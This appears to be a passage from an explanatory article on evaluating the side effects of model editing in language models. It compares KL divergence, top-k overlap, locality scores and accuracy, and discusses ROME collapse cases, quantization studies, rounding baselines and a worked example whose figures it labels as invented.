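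Top-k overlap can't always distinguish a swap between synonyms from a swap to a wrong answer, because it ignores the order of the top k tokens. In the example, "Massachusetts" and "MIT" are probably both among the five most likely tokens before and after the edit, so swapping them leaves the top-5 overlap unchanged. The swap with "Stanford" also leaves it unchanged.

A better solution is to compare the answers' meanings. Researchers can sample several answers from each model, have a person or another language model group those that state the same fact, and compare each group's share before and after the edit. "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and "MIT" then form one group with a share of 0.80 both times, so the divergence is zero. "Stanford" stays in a separate group, so the divergence there is still 0.44 nats. This answers the objection for both synonyms and new openings, but it takes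 far more work than reading probabilities from one run, and whoever groups the answers can make mistakes.

### A perfect locality score for a ruined model

The remaining reply is that large hidden changes have accompanied severe damage. The best-known evidence comes from *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and concerns small models that were already old. The researchers made single edits with ROME, each starting from the unedited model. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. Another moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto.

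| | Unedited | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | – | 1 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 68.39 | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| PIQA accuracy | 0.708 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Consistency | – | 69.1 | 43.7 |
| Fluency | – | 612 | 643 |

PIQA is a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. After the Motion edit, the model did little better than that, yet the edit had a perfect locality score. The Vanderbilt edit left the model's ability intact but got the worst possible locality score. Locality was either 1 or 0 for each edit here, so it probably depended on a single question, while perplexity covered many sentences. The rise in perplexity means the model's average loss grew by 4.5 nats per token.

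Two other common scores were no better at revealing the collapse. Consistency, which measures how closely the model's text resembles reference texts, was higher for the collapsed model. Fluency, which drops when text is repetitive, was only slightly lower.

Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a quick warning sign, because running a full set of tests after every edit would take too long. To check that perplexity reflects ability, they needed models with many degrees of damage, so they made 23 edited versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. They chose the editor and number of edits for each version to reach a target perplexity. Twenty targets were spread between the unedited model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. For example, one ROME edit raised Llama 2's perplexity to 9,613, and 18 edits with fine-tuning raised it to 97.

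Yang and colleagues then tested all three models on PIQA, on choosing plausible endings, and on predicting the last word of a passage. They also gave Llama 2 three tests of knowledge and reading. Performance fell as perplexity rose, with a significant rank correlation on every test. But the versions ranged from healthy to completely broken, so the correlation doesn't show that perplexity can tell which of two healthy models is better. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic changes.

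They then counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse and searched for single edits that caused one. Of the four editors they tried on CounterFact and zsRE, only ROME caused any collapses, and only on CounterFact, with 77 cases in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2.

Only 77 of CounterFact's records (0.35%) broke GPT-2 XL. Even if specificity fell to zero in all of them, the average over the dataset would drop by no more than 0.35 percentage points. A random sample of 200 edits would miss all 77 about half the time. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overlooked the problem because they relied on averages or tested only samples.

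### What caused the collapses

The main cause turned out to be an error in ROME's code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced it to the number by which ROME divides its weight change. In the published formula this is $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$, where $k_*$ is the subject's average key. The code used the average key in one place and, in the other, the key $k_u$ of the subject with no text before it:

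$$(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_u.$$

The two keys are usually similar. The edit divides by a number calculated from them, which averaged 9.6 in ordinary edits of GPT-2 XL but 0.04 in the collapse cases. Dividing by a number about 240 times smaller made the weight change far too large.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". The first token has no text before it, and its key in these models is very different from the keys of later tokens. Llama 3 and Mistral did not have this problem because their tokenizers insert a special token before the text. Removing that token made these models collapse too. The 21 cases in Llama 2 had subjects that end in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

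Using the average key in both places prevented the collapses. Across GPT-2 XL's collapse cases, the change lowered the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 70.7. However, only 5% of these edits succeeded until the researchers also put random text in front of the test prompts, which raised the rate to 100%. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently reported the same mismatch, and its correction made the weight changes orders of magnitude smaller. It also found that during a long series of ROME edits, the model would collapse whenever one of these faulty edits came up.

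The single-edit collapses therefore do little to show that a normal edit endangers a model. They are still good evidence against the locality score, because it should detect a ruined model regardless of the cause, and it did not.

Models still collapse after many edits. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, 3,000 CounterFact edits with either ROME or AlphaEdit cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on general tests by more than half. Two older fine-tuning editors, FT-L and FT-M, lowered it from 62 to 15 and 31, respectively. The study that explained ROME's single-edit collapses left collapse after many edits for later work. This kind of collapse is at least easy to detect, because top-1 agreement on unrelated prompts was below 16% for all four editors.

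### Large shifts in working models

Other models have kept nearly all their abilities despite large shifts, as Llama did after UltraEdit's CounterFact edits and LocFT-BF's zsRE edits. Research on compressed models gives a cleaner comparison. Felicio used two pruning methods to remove some of Gemma-3-4B's weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, both pruned versions diverged from the original by 0.10 nats, and nearly the same share of their top tokens had changed. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8.

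Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Over each full set, versions with higher KL divergence tended to have lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of –0.72 and –0.86. Among the versions closest to the original models, the correlations were 0.00 and –0.24, neither significant. Using the median, the 90th or 99th percentile, or top-1 agreement instead of the mean didn't predict scores any better.

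The correlation is missing partly because they set the cutoff for these closest versions at the point where it stopped being significant. A more direct explanation is that, even among these versions, KL divergence tracked how many answers switched between right and wrong, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but its link to whether the switches were improvements was weak and varied by task.

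A small average KL divergence is mildly reassuring. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding noise to the weights of six models. Their accuracy stayed at its original level while KL divergence was below 0.01, then fell roughly in proportion as the divergence grew. Edits aren't random noise, so 0.01 can't serve as a safety limit for them.

A large divergence is therefore a reason to inspect a model, but it doesn't prove harm. A few prompts can also be badly changed even when the average divergence is small. By Markov's inequality, if the average is $d$, the share of prompts with a divergence of at least $t$ can be as high as $d/t$. With an average of 0.05 nats, as many as one prompt in 20 could have a divergence of 1 nat.

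Damage from edits tends to concentrate in this way. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for side effects among about 30,000 facts from a knowledge graph. An edit mainly affected facts whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them, were close to that of the edited fact, even if the two had no obvious connection. The best existing editor they tested severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. Tests meant to find the worst damage should therefore include prompts about facts with embeddings close to that of the edited fact, as well as random prompts.

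### What to compare a divergence with

A divergence is easier to interpret next to one from a change known to be harmless. The simplest such change is to run the same model again, so that only rounding differs. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, processed the same text in two ways that should give identical results. One run processed the whole text at once, and the other processed it token by token, reusing stored intermediate results. The divergence between the runs was 0.00000000008 nats with 32-bit numbers, 0.00002 with the 16-bit format FP16 and 0.001 with BF16.

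Rounding can't explain MEMIT's divergence of 0.43 nats, which is about 400 times the BF16 figure, but it could account for much of a reported divergence of 0.002 nats. Small divergences are also hard to compute accurately. PyTorch's standard function understated the BF16 value by 19% and returned a negative number for the FP16 value. Researchers can avoid most of this error by computing divergence from the model's raw token scores instead of rounded probabilities.

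Training a model twice, changing only the random seed, gives a baseline that allows more divergence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures the KL divergence between such models. Nobody would normally call either one a damaged copy of the other, so the divergence between them shows how much variation people already accept. The paper also separates its results by type of word, such as nouns and function words. The same split would be useful for edited models, because a new opening like "He" would mostly affect function words and a changed city would affect nouns.

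*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares many kinds of models on one scale, measured in bits per byte of text. Multiplying by 0.69 and by the average number of bytes per token converts this to nats per token. With four bytes per token, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 nats per token.

The baseline should come from the same prompts as the result. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models in which one had clearly more changed top tokens than the other. KL divergence was lower for the more changed model in only 0.2% of pairs when both measurements used the same original model and texts, but in 10.8% when the models and texts differed. The corresponding figure for total variation distance when they differed was 1.3%. In mathematics problems, for instance, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and a few uncertain ones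 account for most of the average divergence. Felicio therefore recommends reporting total variation distance separately for each set of texts when readers need to compare results across papers.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a team writes 1,000 new facts into a model and tests it on three sets of prompts. The team also runs the unedited model twice on the neighborhood prompts to measure the effect of rounding. The figures in this example are invented.

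| | Unedited model, run twice | Random unrelated prompts | Neighborhood prompts | Prompts that should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Mean KL (nats) | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| Median KL | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Top-1 agreement | 99.5% | 96% | 88% | 21% |
| Top-10 overlap | 99% | 93% | 84% | 45% |

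The last column shouldn't count against the edit, and averaging it with the others would make the edit look much worse. For the prompts in that column, the team needs to know how many of the new answers are right.

The figures for the neighborhood prompts measure how much the output changed, but not whether the answers got worse. The mean change is 210 times the rounding baseline, so the edit did change the output. The median is a quarter of the mean, and the 99th percentile is 15 times as high, so a minority of prompts changed much more than the rest. Top-10 overlap is 84%, meaning one or two of the ten most likely tokens are new on a typical prompt.

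To find out, the team samples ten answers from each model for the 20 most changed neighborhood prompts, and someone reads them without knowing which model wrote each one. On 12 prompts, the edited model states the same facts in other words. On six it often gives the edit target, and on two it gives some other wrong answer. These prompts reveal the kinds of errors that occur, but they can't be used to estimate how common errors are because they are the worst cases.

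To estimate the rate of lost facts, the team reads the answers to 100 random neighborhood prompts. On three of them, the edited model usually gets a fact wrong that the unedited model usually got right. The estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The team can report that the edit changed the output on many related prompts, that much of the change was in wording, and that the model lost a small share of facts, often replacing them with the edit target. Whether these changes are acceptable depends on what the model is used for.

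### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is the right measure for a system that chooses from a fixed list and always takes the top answer. Suppose a program uses a language model to sort customers' emails among five departments. It compares the probabilities of the five department names and forwards each email to the most likely one. A shift in probability among other tokens doesn't affect where the email goes, so KL divergence over the full vocabulary would mostly measure changes that don't matter. If the company has a set of correctly labelled emails, it should measure accuracy on those.

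If an edited model routes emails to departments, its evaluation should also include a count of the emails that now go to a different department, because new errors and new correct choices can cancel out in the average. Felicio recommends counting changed decisions directly whenever the original and edited models can both run on the task, since this takes no more computing than calculating a divergence. If another program needs exactly the same choices as before, this count matters more than accuracy.

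Accuracy is not enough if the program uses the probabilities for anything besides choosing the top department. Suppose it passes an email to staff whenever the top department's probability is below 0.80. An edit that lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.70 on every email would leave accuracy unchanged, but staff would have to sort all the emails by hand. A chatbot that samples its replies has no fixed list of answers, so its developers need to compare distributions and read a sample of what it writes.
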